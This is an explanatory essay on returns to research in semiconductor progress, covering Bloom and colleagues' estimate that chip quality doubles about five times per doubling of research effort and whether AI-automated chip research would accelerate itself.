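# Returns to research in semiconductor progress, and whether AI research on chips could accelerate itself

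## When does research on chips speed itself up?

A computer chip is a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that carries microscopic electronic switches called transistors. Since the early 1970s, engineers have doubled the number of transistors they can fit into a given area about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. Over fifty years, that pace gives 25 doublings, an increase of about 34 million times. Chips have also become faster over the same period, and each calculation costs less and uses less electricity.

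Moore's law describes what engineers have achieved, and nothing in physics guarantees it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping up its pace takes many times more researchers than it did in the early 1970s. Progress stayed exponential because the industry kept enlarging its research effort. Economists use the term "returns to research" for how much further a technology advances when more people work on it.

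These returns now also matter because artificial intelligence (AI) runs on chips. If AI systems could do the research that improves chips, each improvement would allow more AI to run and do more research. Whether progress would then keep accelerating or gradually fade depends largely on how high the returns are.

No company makes an advanced chip alone. Designers such as Nvidia, whose processors do much of the world's AI computing, choose a chip's circuits and their layout. Most designers own no factories, so manufacturers make the chips for them in plants known as fabs. The most important manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan, while Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States both design and make chips. Manufacturers buy their machines from toolmakers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and American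 and Japanese firms sell much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip. Other firms, many of them Japanese, supply the silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings and very pure gases and chemicals.

Research goes on at all of these stages. A designer can get more computing out of the same transistors by arranging them differently, and a toolmaker can make smaller transistors possible. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, treats chip design and ASML's research as larger sources of progress than basic materials science, whose results can take a very long time to reach a factory.

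### The chip-technology loop

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good did not say which part of the machine would improve. Forethought separates three possibilities. AI could write better AI software, which needs no new hardware. AI and robots could build more chip factories. AI could also improve the chips, so that the same number of factories produces more computing power.

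That last possibility is the chip-technology loop, in which AI improves chip designs, manufacturing processes or tools, the better chips run more AI, and that AI does more chip research. When the loop is complete, AI does all the thinking in the research departments of Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and related companies, but not the physical laboratory work. Chip researchers have to test their ideas on physical equipment, which makes their work harder to automate than software research and may also slow down an AI that has replaced them. The simple model that follows leaves out this difficulty and treats research as thinking only.

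### An equation for progress

Most analyses of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the technology of a whole economy. Applied to chips, it reads:

dH/dt = E^λ × H^(1−β)

H is the quality of chips, for example price-performance, the computing performance per inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware. The left side, dH/dt, is the rate at which quality improves. E is research effort, measured as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Economists call this equation an idea production function because it relates researchers to the ideas they produce, as a factory's production function relates workers and machines to goods. The full equation also has a constant multiplying the right side, but a suitable choice of units makes it 1.

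Dividing both sides by H gives the growth rate of chip quality:

growth rate of H = E^λ × H^(−β)

The two exponents describe different ways in which research can yield less than expected. The parallel-work exponent, λ (lambda), measures how much faster progress gets when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.4, they make progress only 1.32 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. Economists call this stepping on toes. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring such exponents, cites a meta-analysis that found that the effect is fairly strong in research generally.

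The difficulty exponent, β (beta), measures how fast a researcher's contribution to growth shrinks as earlier discoveries make chips better. Bloom and colleagues write growth as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. When λ is 1, research productivity in the equation above is H^(−β), so a doubling of chip quality cuts it by 13% if β is 0.2 and by three quarters if β is 2. If β were 0, ideas would never get harder to find and a research staff of fixed size could keep chips improving exponentially forever, but the history of Moore's law rules this out for chips.

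### The returns parameter

Neither exponent alone shows how much progress a growing research effort buys. Their ratio does:

r = λ/β

This is the returns parameter. It also has a meaning that needs no exponents. Suppose that research effort and chip quality both grow at constant rates, as they roughly did for decades. Growth in H is then constant, so E^λ × H^(−β) has to be constant too, and the gain from more researchers must exactly cancel the loss from harder problems. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

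λ × (growth rate of E) = β × (growth rate of H)

and therefore

r = (growth rate of H) / (growth rate of E)

If chip quality doubles every two years while research effort doubles every ten, quality doubles five times for each doubling of effort, so r is 5.

Growth rates here and below are continuous, meaning the change in the natural logarithm per year, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate. In the example just given, quality grows at 34.7% a year and effort at 6.9%, a ratio of exactly 5. Year-on-year percentages for the same history would be 41.4% and 7.2%, a ratio of 5.8.

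It is reasonable to assume a steady path if effort has grown exponentially for long enough. If chips improved faster than r times the growth rate of effort, problems would get harder more quickly than new researchers arrived, and progress would slow towards the steady rate. If chips improved more slowly than that, progress would speed up towards it. But the adjustment takes time, so over a short or irregular stretch of history the ratio of the two growth rates can be a poor estimate of λ/β. Erdil and colleagues consider this ratio decent for rough calculations but warn that in realistic cases it can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

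Many writers instead define r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research, meaning all the research ever done on the problem, doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that technology depends on all the work people have put into it so far, so a company that doubles its research staff overnight does not immediately double its technology. Under this definition, 200 people working for a year count as twice the cumulative input of 100 people working for the same time.

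The equation leads to the same place. With λ at 1, its solution is

H^β = (starting H)^β + β × (research done since the start)

Once chips are much better than they were at the start, the first term on the right is negligible, and H is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β. Since λ is 1, that power is r. Doubling cumulative research therefore multiplies chip quality by 2^r, which is 32 for r = 5 and 1.41 for r = 0.5. If λ is not 1, the power is still r as long as research effort grows exponentially, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as current effort.

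### Letting AI do the research

In the history of chips so far, better chips have not directly produced more chip researchers. Companies had to hire them, and E grew for reasons outside the equation. Full automation changes that. Suppose AI supplies all the research effort and the budget stays constant. Effort is spending divided by the wage of a researcher, and the "wage" of an AI researcher is the cost of the computing it needs. When chips deliver twice the computing per dollar, that wage halves, and the same money pays for twice as many AI researchers. So E rises in proportion to H. With units that make the two equal, the equation becomes

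dH/dt = H^λ × H^(1−β) = H^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by H once more gives

growth rate of H = H^(λ−β)

In this simplest model, the threshold for self-acceleration is r = 1, where λ equals β and growth is exponential at a constant rate. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as chips improve, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls as chips improve.

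When humans do the research, an industry with r = 5 improves its chips five times as fast as it adds researchers. If AI researchers running on those chips replace the humans and spending stays constant, research effort grows as fast as chip quality. That is five times faster than before, and more than enough to make up for harder problems. An industry with r = 0.5 had to add human researchers twice as fast as its chips improved to keep progress steady. After the same switch to AI, its number of researchers grows only as fast as chip quality, which is half the rate that steady progress requires.

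Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. The loop exists in both industries: better chips lead to more research, which leads to better chips. This feedback accelerates progress only if each round returns enough to meet the growing needs of the next. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a simple example. Suppose 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of that output, 2 units, goes back in as new input, so input grows by 1%. Once input reaches 400 units, 1% growth takes 4 new units, so output must have reached 40 to keep the same pace. If output has reached only 30, then 3 units go back in and growth slows to 0.75%, even though the feedback continues and the system is larger than before.

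Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach the same three regimes by a more general method. They trace every path by which the level of a technology affects the speed of its own improvement, multiply the elasticities along each path (an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another), and add up the products. Progress accelerates without outside help if the sum is greater than 1. The chip-technology loop has two paths. One runs through existing knowledge and has elasticity 1 − β. The other runs through the AI researchers that better chips make affordable and has elasticity λ. The sum, 1 − β + λ, is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

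Cunningham and colleagues also give a real example of a feedback loop below its threshold, in AI research itself. They roughly estimate that, since coding agents came into use, each one-point gain in AI capability on an index of benchmark results has raised the productivity of AI research by around 9%. That increase would have to be about 15% for AI progress to accelerate by itself, though they add that the 9% figure has been rising. The estimate covers improvements in AI algorithms and doesn't apply to chips, but it shows how a field can move fast with visible help from AI and still fall short of self-sustaining acceleration.

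Research can be fast without accelerating, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds a model of AI research around this distinction. Burtsev, a researcher at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, borrows an idea from epidemiology. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other, however many are already ill. For AI, Burtsev divides the boost that a small improvement gives to later research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements snowball if this ratio is above 1. If we measure progress by the logarithm of chip quality, the boost in the chip equation is λ and the rate at which progress gets harder is β, so Burtsev's ratio is r.

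A bigger budget does not change the threshold. Doubling spending on AI chip researchers immediately multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but the rate then still rises or falls from its new level according to λ − β. A burst of rapid progress after automation would therefore be poor evidence that the threshold had been passed. Stronger evidence would be later doublings coming faster than earlier ones.

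### What the simple threshold leaves out

The assumption of constant spending probably makes the test too strict, because better AI would raise economic output, and firms and governments would put some of the extra output into research. Erdil and colleagues use a small growth model in which output also builds up capital and research inputs grow with that capital. Growth in this model explodes if r + α exceeds 1, where α is the exponent on capital in the production of goods, so an r somewhat below 1 would be enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to several fields of research that help one another and help to finance one another. In its model, growth becomes explosive when all the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if the chip-technology loop would not do so alone.

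The model is also conservative in another respect. The philosopher Toby Ord, who derives the threshold from Jones's equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that only the amount of labour explodes in such models, so the AI researchers become more numerous but no more capable. Since a developer could also use the extra computing power to train more capable systems, Ord regards the model as something like a lower bound.

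Other simplifications have the opposite effect. AI may do only part of the research, which would raise the threshold above 1. AI researchers without enough laboratories may achieve less than the same number of humans who had them. The model also treats every dollar's worth of computing as if it came from the newest chips, although older chips stay in use for years.

### Two cases worked through

Suppose first that λ is 1 and β is 0.2, so that r is 5. The growth rate of chip quality is H^0.8. Each time H doubles, the growth rate goes up by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and the next doubling takes 1/1.74 = 0.57 times as long as the one before. The doubling times form a shrinking geometric series. If the first doubling takes a time T, the whole endless series, with the first doubling included, adds up to

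T × (1 + 0.574 + 0.574² + …) = T / (1 − 0.574) ≈ 2.35 T

If λ stays at 1 and β rises to 2, r is 0.5. The growth rate is then H^(−1), which halves whenever H doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The equation reduces to dH/dt = 1, so chip quality keeps rising by the same absolute amount each year, but that amount is a shrinking percentage of the current level.

The table compares the two cases with the exponential one. In each, the first doubling takes two years, the pace of Moore's law. That figure is only a convenient starting point, since automated research might begin at a different pace.

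| | r = 5 (β = 0.2) | r = 1 (β = 1) | r = 0.5 (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 1.15 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| Third | 0.66 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| Fourth | 0.38 years | 2 years | 16 years |
| Fifth | 0.22 years | 2 years | 32 years |
| Total time for a 32-fold gain | 4.4 years | 10 years | 62 years |

The ratio r determines whether doublings get shorter or longer, while the difference λ − β determines how quickly they do so. Two models with the same r can have different values of λ − β. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a starting value of 0.4 for λ in hardware research. Dividing that by 5.2, a published estimate of r, gives a β of 0.077. In the fully automated loop above, these values make each doubling take 0.80 times as long as the last, and the whole series lasts about five times the first doubling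 time instead of 2.35 times. Progress still accelerates, but less sharply. Estimates of r are more reliable than estimates of either exponent, so it is easier to predict whether doublings will get shorter or longer than how quickly they will change.

Taken literally, the r = 5 case predicts infinitely good chips after 4.7 years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects to see one. Some factor missing from the equation must become dominant before then, and for chips, physical limits are an obvious candidate. Forethought roughly estimates that the present kind of chip technology could improve about a hundredfold, which the r = 5 case reaches after 4.6 years. The absurd part of the forecast, from a hundredfold gain to infinity, takes up only the final six weeks, so removing it leaves most of the predicted acceleration in place.

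Progress would probably slow before chips reached the limit. As easy improvements run out, β should rise and r should fall. Once r drops below 1, progress stops accelerating, though chips keep improving. A real industry that began at r = 5 would therefore follow an S-shaped curve, and how much it gained before the curve flattened would depend on how long r stayed high.

Delay is a more immediate problem for the fast case, and the calculation leaves it out. The fifth doubling in the table takes eleven weeks, but chipmakers need many months to bring a new technology into their fabs and produce a useful stock of chips. In Burtsev's model, such a delay does not change the threshold but caps how fast gains can compound. Ord proves that if each cycle of a feedback loop takes a fixed amount of time, growth can still be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large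 the gain per cycle.

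## How much more research does Moore's law need than it once did?

The r of about 5 used in the fast case above comes from the best-known study of chip research. Bloom and colleagues compared the pace of Moore's law with the growth of the semiconductor industry's research effort between 1971 and 2014. Effort rose 18-fold, but progress was no faster at the end than at the beginning. This can look like evidence that the field is running out of ideas, so such a high estimate of the returns to research may seem surprising.

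### What the study measured

Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistors per processor grew 35% a year for the whole period, based on the two-year doubling of Moore's law, instead of measuring progress year by year. They used transistor counts as the output of research because Moore's law originally referred to them, though they mention cost and computing per watt as alternatives. They also noted that there always seem to be claims that Moore's law is slowing down. A slowdown would lower r and, they argue, strengthen their finding, because the extra research would then have produced even less progress.

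The economists measured the input by adding up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip manufacturing equipment worldwide. Conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung also did research on many other products, so the economists used each firm's patents to estimate what share of its research concerned semiconductors. They included early leaders that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, because leaving them out would have made the starting level too low and the growth too high. Intel, which later outspent every other chip firm, accounted for just 0.4% of the total in 1971.

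They then divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, and called the result the effective number of researchers. In a review for the OECD, the economist Matt Clancy gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. The industry has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. Its spending has quadrupled only because the whole economy has become richer, and its research uses no more of the country's skilled labour than before.

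The 18-fold increase is therefore in the effective number of researchers, although people often read it as a headcount. Even the abstract of the published article refers to "the number of researchers required today". In Clancy's example, if half the money goes on equipment and materials, the industry employs 500 scientists in each year, not 1,000. The actual number of chip researchers would have grown 18-fold only if salaries had kept the same share of research budgets and chip researchers' pay had risen in line with other graduates' pay. If equipment took a growing share, the headcount grew more slowly than the effective number.

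But measuring effort by spending has advantages. It counts research equipment, which a headcount would miss, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as they earn less. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with average income per person in place of graduate wages and got similar results.

An 18-fold rise in research over 43 years is growth of about 6.8% a year. Since the study holds the Moore's law growth rate at 35% throughout, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, which is a decline of about 6.8% a year, or a halving about every ten years.

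The published article and the September 2017 working paper both give the 18-fold rise, but in a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues put it at 78-fold, or 10.1% a year, which would make r about 3.5. They had not yet used patents to estimate the chip research of conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. In that draft, Intel's share of all chip research in 1971 was 2.7%, nearly seven times the later figure. The revision therefore seems to have added much early research that the draft had missed, which raised the starting level and so lowered the growth rate. Even in the later version, the increase ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how the economists add up the industry's spending.

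### Falling productivity and high returns

Research productivity is proportional to H^(−β), where H is the number of transistors, so it falls at β times the growth rate of H. Bloom and colleagues divide the fall in productivity, about 7% a year, by the growth in transistor counts, 35% a year, and get a β of 0.2. They assume that λ is 1, so r is 1/β, or about 5. Counting doublings gives the same answer. Over the 43 years, transistor counts doubled 21.5 times and research effort doubled 4.2 times, so output doubled 5.1 times for each doubling of effort.

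Comparing chips with other fields shows why a steep fall in research productivity does not imply a high β. The figures for growth, yearly decline and β come from the working paper, and the last two columns follow from β.

| | Growth of output per year | Fall in research productivity per year | β | r | Fall in research productivity each time output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 35% | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 | 13% |
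| US corn yields | about 1.5% | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 | 96% |
| Productivity of the US economy | about 1.5% | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 | 91% |

Research productivity fell at nearly the same yearly rate for corn as for chips. But chips doubled in quality every two years, while corn yields grew at a rate that would take 46 years to double them, so chips lost far less research productivity with each doubling. If chips had lost 96% with each doubling, as corn did, sustaining Moore's law would have required more than twenty times as much research after two years.

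The yearly fall in research productivity doesn't by itself determine β. When progress is steady, research productivity falls as fast as research effort grows, so the 6.8% measures how quickly the industry expanded its research. Bloom and colleagues attribute this expansion to demand, since almost every part of the economy uses computers and better chips were worth paying for even as they became harder to develop. Research productivity can fall steeply even in a field with plenty of good ideas left, simply because research spending is rising quickly.

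Bloom and colleagues call 0.2 the smallest β among their case studies, but their table contains one exception, a cotton series in which research productivity rose and β was −0.9. That negative value is probably a quirk of the data, because a second cotton series, based on a different measure of research, gives 2.5. For the whole economy, β is 3.4 in the working paper. Erdil and colleagues quote an r of about 0.32 from the published version, which corresponds to a β of 3.1. On either figure, the economy has to double its research effort about three times to double its productivity once, while the chip industry doubles its productivity about five times with each doubling of research effort.

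The value of λ has little effect on r here, because the estimate of β changes in proportion to it. If researchers duplicate one another's work, some of the apparent loss of productivity comes from crowding, and later ideas are not as hard to find as they seem. When Bloom and colleagues set λ at 0.75, research productivity for chips falls by 5.1% a year rather than 6.8%. The estimate of β drops from 0.2 to 0.15, so r (0.75/0.15) is still 5.

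### Is constant research productivity the right benchmark?

Much of the argument about *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* has been over what "harder" means. Bloom and colleagues were testing an assumption that many economists' growth models make, that β is 0 and a technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people researching it. The assumption matters for policy because it implies that a permanent subsidy for research would permanently raise economic growth.

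Research on chips has clearly become less productive. If its productivity had stayed constant, an 18-fold increase in research effort would have raised the growth rate from 35% to 630% a year. By 2014, the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling every 40 days.

Critics reply that nobody should have expected this. In *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) asked, "But why should that be the benchmark?" Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, argued in 2018 that we should by default expect exponentially rising inputs to produce steady progress in any field. If psychology's first ten researchers made ten textbook-worthy discoveries in a generation, we would not expect today's experimental psychologists, who number about 100,000, to make 100,000 such discoveries. If economic growth had kept pace with the number of researchers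 since 1930, it would now be about 50% a year.

Alexander also asked whether it was fair to compare a percentage increase in transistors with an absolute number of scientists. He reports that Michael Webb, one of the study's four authors, answered by describing a discovery as a percentage improvement. A new material that makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension lets a manufacturer fit 5% more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. If discoveries work like this and each takes the same amount of work to find, a constant number of researchers should produce constant percentage growth.

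The first half of Webb's argument is persuasive for chips, since shrinking a transistor helps in proportion to how many there are. The data contradict the second half, because a 5% reduction took far more work in 2014 than in 1971.

The blog Nintil reanalyzed the study's data in 2020, using other sets of firms and adjusting for consumer prices instead of wages. The decline remained, and Nintil doubts that any plausible selection of the data would remove it. But Nintil thinks the model is at fault. It compares the study to a meta-analysis that finds evidence of psychic powers, because when a standard method leads to such a strange conclusion, the method itself may be wrong. Nintil also sees no sign that science used to work well and then began to fail, since the long-run trends look much the same in every decade.

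Clancy traces the disagreement to two ideas of what counts as equal progress. Between 1980 and 2008, research on American crops stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. An extra 1.5 bushels was a gain of 1.5% when the yield was 100 bushels, but only 1% when it was 150. Bloom and colleagues would conclude that ideas were getting harder to find because the percentage gain shrank, while others would disagree because the gain in bushels stayed the same.

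Research productivity in chips fell by a factor of 18 by the percentage standard but rose by a factor of roughly 165,000 by the absolute standard. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors that engineers added to a chip each year rose about 3 million-fold, while research effort rose 18-fold.

Both verdicts describe the same history, and r is the same in both because it is the ratio of two growth rates. Alexander suggests comparing the absolute number of transistors with the absolute number of scientists, which would show "two similar exponential trends". The trends are similar in that both are exponential, but on a logarithmic scale the line for transistors is about five times as steep as the line for research effort, so r is about five.

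Bloom and colleagues are right that a common assumption in growth theory fails, and that chips could not have kept improving at 35% a year without ever more research. But as their critics point out, this does not mean chip researchers became less able or their companies worse run. The two sides also disagree less than the argument suggests. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They favour models with a positive β, in which exponential progress requires exponentially growing research, as Alexander says we should expect. Clancy finds broad agreement on the data.

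The absolute standard is more useful for the chip-technology loop. Constant absolute gains from constant effort correspond to a β of 1. If λ is also 1, then r is 1, which is the threshold for self-acceleration in the simplest model. Chip research, with a β of 0.2, did far better than this standard requires, while research in the economy as a whole, with a β above 3, did worse.

A more recent criticism, made in a 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, is that ideas are as easy to find as ever but markets have become worse at turning them into economic growth. According to the article, American firms obtain at least as many patents per research dollar as they did in 1977, and several times as many "breakthrough" patents, those that later inventions build on. This may well explain part of the high β for the whole economy. It has less bearing on chips, because the study measures their output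 by the transistors in actual products. An r calculated from chips therefore already covers every step from an idea to a finished processor, and only finished processors can run AI.

### Did the extra research cause the progress?

The value of r does depend on an assumption that both sides of the argument over benchmarks mostly take for granted. Erdil and colleagues point out that the estimates are reliable only if the equation for progress is correct and λ is well above 0, meaning that more research produces faster progress. The study's data do not establish this. Erdil and colleagues make the point mainly about the whole economy, but they add that a similar criticism applies to the other fields.

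The evidence for chips is a growth rate that the study holds constant and a research series that rises fairly smoothly. The data would look the same if chips would have improved by about 35% a year anyway and companies had raised their research budgets only because they were selling more chips. In that case, λ and β would both be close to 0. Their ratio could still be 5, but adding researchers, whether human or AI, would hardly speed up progress.

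This is hard to believe, taken literally, of an industry where engineers have to develop each new generation of manufacturing technology before anyone can use it. Erdil and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons of this kind to trust the equation. But such reasons show only that λ is above 0, and a smooth history cannot show how far above. Periods when research effort changed sharply would be better evidence, because researchers could see whether the pace of progress changed with it.

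## Whose research should count as the input?

The r of about 5 depends on an 18-fold rise in research effort, and that figure depends on a list of 41 companies. Bloom and colleagues had to decide which firms belonged on the list and how much of each firm's research was about chips. Neither decision is obvious. A new processor draws on the work of designers, manufacturers, toolmakers and materials suppliers, but also on research at universities and government laboratories, and on design software from specialist firms, which engineers use to lay out and check billions of transistors.

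In a complete chip-technology loop, AI would have to do all the research that chip progress needs, so the ideal series would count all of it. But an incomplete series can still give the right r if the missing research grew as fast as the rest, because r depends on the growth of research effort, not its size. If the missing research grew faster, the series understates the growth in total effort and the estimate of r is too high. If it grew more slowly, the estimate is too low.

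### Weighting companies by their patents

Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's research spending by the share of its US patents in H01L, the semiconductor class in the International Patent Classification, smoothed over several years. If a firm spends $1 billion on research and a fifth of its patents are in H01L, it adds $200 million to the research input.

The "narrow" series weights every firm's research by the share of its patents in the semiconductor class. The "broad" series does this only for conglomerates such as IBM, RCA and Toshiba, and counts all the research of specialists such as Intel. The semiconductor share of Intel's patents fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so the narrow series leaves out more than nine tenths of Intel's recent research.

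Intel kept working on chips, but H01L mostly covers semiconductor devices and ways of making them, and patents on how a processor organises its calculations usually fall into other classes. So the narrow series comes closer to measuring research on making transistors smaller, while the broad series includes much more processor design. The study measures progress by transistor counts, which is a reason to use the narrow series. The broad series seems more suitable for AI, which needs computing performance rather than transistors as such.

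In some versions, the economists also halved the weight of the conglomerates and of newer firms, such as Micron and SK Hynix, that focus on memory chips or on chips for cars and televisions. Even the semiconductor patents of these firms may have little to do with Moore's law.

The table gives the results for 1971 to 2014. The last column is 35%, the yearly growth in transistor counts, divided by the growth in research effort.

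| Research counted | Increase in effort | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and newer firms halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad, with conglomerates and newer firms halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD only (narrow) | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

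The baseline appears to be the broad series without the halving. If so, halving the weight of some firms raises the growth in total research from 18-fold to 26-fold. Halving can raise growth only if those firms' share of the research fell over the period, and a rise this large means they did more than half of all chip research in 1971. This may be the weakest part of the estimate, because the value of r depends heavily on how much of a few conglomerates' research concerned semiconductors in 1971, and the only evidence for that is their patents.

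The r of 2.6 for Intel reflects the spending of one very successful firm and is almost certainly too low for the industry as a whole. Intel was three years old in 1971 and did a tiny share of the industry's research. Its research then grew far faster than the industry's, in large part because it took over a leading role that other firms had held. It also relied on tools and materials that other companies developed. Without the patent weighting, r would be even lower. In their January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues counted all of Intel's research and found a 1,265-fold increase, which gives an r of 2.1.

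None of these choices brings r close to the self-acceleration threshold of 1. An r of 1 would require research effort to have grown as fast as transistor counts, which rose about 3 million-fold. The fastest-growing series in the table rose only 352-fold.

### Toolmakers and wages

In the same draft, adding equipment manufacturers to one set of chip firms raises the measured growth in research effort from 25-fold to 78-fold and lowers r from 4.7 to 3.5. Adding them to a wider set of firms raises the growth from 44-fold to 89-fold and lowers r from 4.0 to 3.4. The later revision replaced these figures, but the comparison still suggests that research grew much faster at equipment manufacturers than at chip firms.

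The firms are not sorted very neatly either. The draft lists Applied Materials, a toolmaker, in its wider series "without equipment", and Nintil asks why the data for the later version list ASML as a semiconductor firm.

Toolmakers' research could arguably be left out of the input. Official statistics treat equipment as a separate industry, and if a new machine's price reflects everything it can do, its benefits count toward the equipment makers' productivity. If the price is lower, some of the benefit of toolmakers' research shows up in chip manufacturing. Because of this, the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019), which also studies the productivity of semiconductor manufacturing as an industry, runs that calculation both with and without the toolmakers.

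For the chip-technology loop, toolmakers' research clearly belongs in the series. A transistor count includes the benefit of a better lithography machine, whatever the machine cost. Leaving toolmakers out would also distort the trend, because chipmakers built much of their own equipment in the industry's early years. The series would then include equipment development in 1971, when it was part of chipmakers' budgets, but not in 2014, when other firms did it.

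The choice of wage used to convert research spending into a number of researchers has a smaller effect. As more Americans went to college, the average graduate may have become less talented, so pay for an equally talented graduate may have risen faster than average graduate pay. In that case, research budgets bought fewer additional researchers than the baseline implies. When Bloom and colleagues add one percentage point to yearly wage growth, research productivity falls by 5.8% a year, which gives an r of 6.0. When they use income per person instead of graduate wages, it falls by 5.6% a year and r is 6.3. Their tables don't show the change because β rounds to 0.2 either way.

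American wages may also be wrong for an international industry, and Nintil questions using them for firms in Taiwan and Europe. If chip research moved towards countries where engineers earn less, each dollar bought more researchers over time, so actual research effort grew faster than the series shows and the estimate of r is too high.

### Counting only the firms that shrink transistors

Nintil mainly objects to the choice of firms. The series groups TSMC with companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, and Nintil doubts that either of those two has ever made a chip that belongs on a graph of Moore's law. Intel also spends far more on research than any other chip firm. Its research budget rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while that of AMD, its main rival in processors, rose 2.4-fold.

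Nintil discusses whether ideas got harder to find or Intel got worse at finding them. Between 2016 and 2020, AMD's processors became about six times as fast on a common speed test, while Intel's became only 1.5 times as fast. Comparing these gains with each company's own research budget makes AMD's research look more productive than it was, because TSMC makes AMD's chips and AMD's budget leaves out the research behind the manufacturing process, which Intel's includes. Nintil therefore adds TSMC's research spending to AMD's, and still finds that Intel's spending grew more. The period was also unusual for both firms, because AMD was catching up with Intel while Intel's new manufacturing processes were badly late.

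In the more useful part of the reworking, Nintil leaves out chip designers and counts only the research spending of TSMC and the equipment suppliers, since these are the firms that make transistors smaller. Their spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, while the American graduate wage in the study's data rose from $48,450 to $92,898. Research effort, measured as spending divided by that wage, therefore rose 8.1-fold.

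Nintil notes that research effort at TSMC and its suppliers rose 8-fold, as much as the narrow series. But it did so in 20 years instead of 43. It therefore grew by 10.5% a year instead of 4.8%, so r is about 3.3, less than half the narrow estimate of 7.3.

Nintil also mistakenly treats the study's 35% as a year-on-year increase, which gives 404 times as many transistors after 20 years. The 35% is a continuous rate, which means doubling about every two years, and ten doublings give a factor of 1,024. With Nintil's lower figure, r would be 2.9, so r is about 3 either way.

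The main reason to replace the baseline with this estimate is that it matches the input to the output more closely, since transistor density depends mainly on manufacturing. But TSMC was still a young company in 1995, and it grew partly because designers stopped running their own factories and handed the work to TSMC. Research that moved from one firm to another was not new research for the industry, so the estimate has the same bias as the one for Intel alone, though probably a milder one. It also covers a later period than the baseline, and returns may have been lower by then. The difference matters for AI because a shift of research between firms has no bearing on future returns, while a real decline after 1995 would make the long-run average too optimistic. Data on TSMC and its suppliers are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

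### Did research effort keep growing after 2014?

The study's research series ends in 2014. Recent models of AI and chip progress assume that effort continued to grow by about 7% a year, and an error in that assumption would directly affect r. Assuming chips kept improving by 35% a year, r would be 8.8 if effort had grown by 4% a year and 3.5 if it had grown by 10%.

For the size of the industry's research, *GATE* gives a rough total of $100 billion a year. It starts from the 2022 research budgets of five companies:

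| Company | Research spending in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Intel | $17.5 billion |
| TSMC | $5.5 billion |
| Nvidia | $5.3 billion |
| AMD | $5.0 billion |
| ASML | $3.4 billion |

The model then assumes that about 100 firms do significant hardware research and that their budgets follow Zipf's law, so the second-largest firm spends half as much as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 is about 5.2, and 5.2 times Intel's $17.5 billion is about $90 billion. The model uses this figure rounded up.

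The five budgets add up to $36.7 billion, so more than 60% of the total comes from the assumed pattern. The pattern does not fit these firms very well, since Zipf's law predicts $8.75 billion for the second-largest spender, but TSMC spent $5.5 billion. Large firms missing from the list, such as Samsung and Qualcomm, may account for the difference. *GATE* treats the total as uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

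This uncertainty doesn't affect r, which depends only on growth, but it greatly affects predictions of what extra money would achieve. In *GATE*, the pace of hardware progress rises with research spending to the power 0.14. If the industry spends $100 billion a year, an extra $50 billion speeds up progress by about 6%. The same sum speeds it up by 28% if the industry spends only $10 billion, and by less than 1% if it spends $1 trillion.

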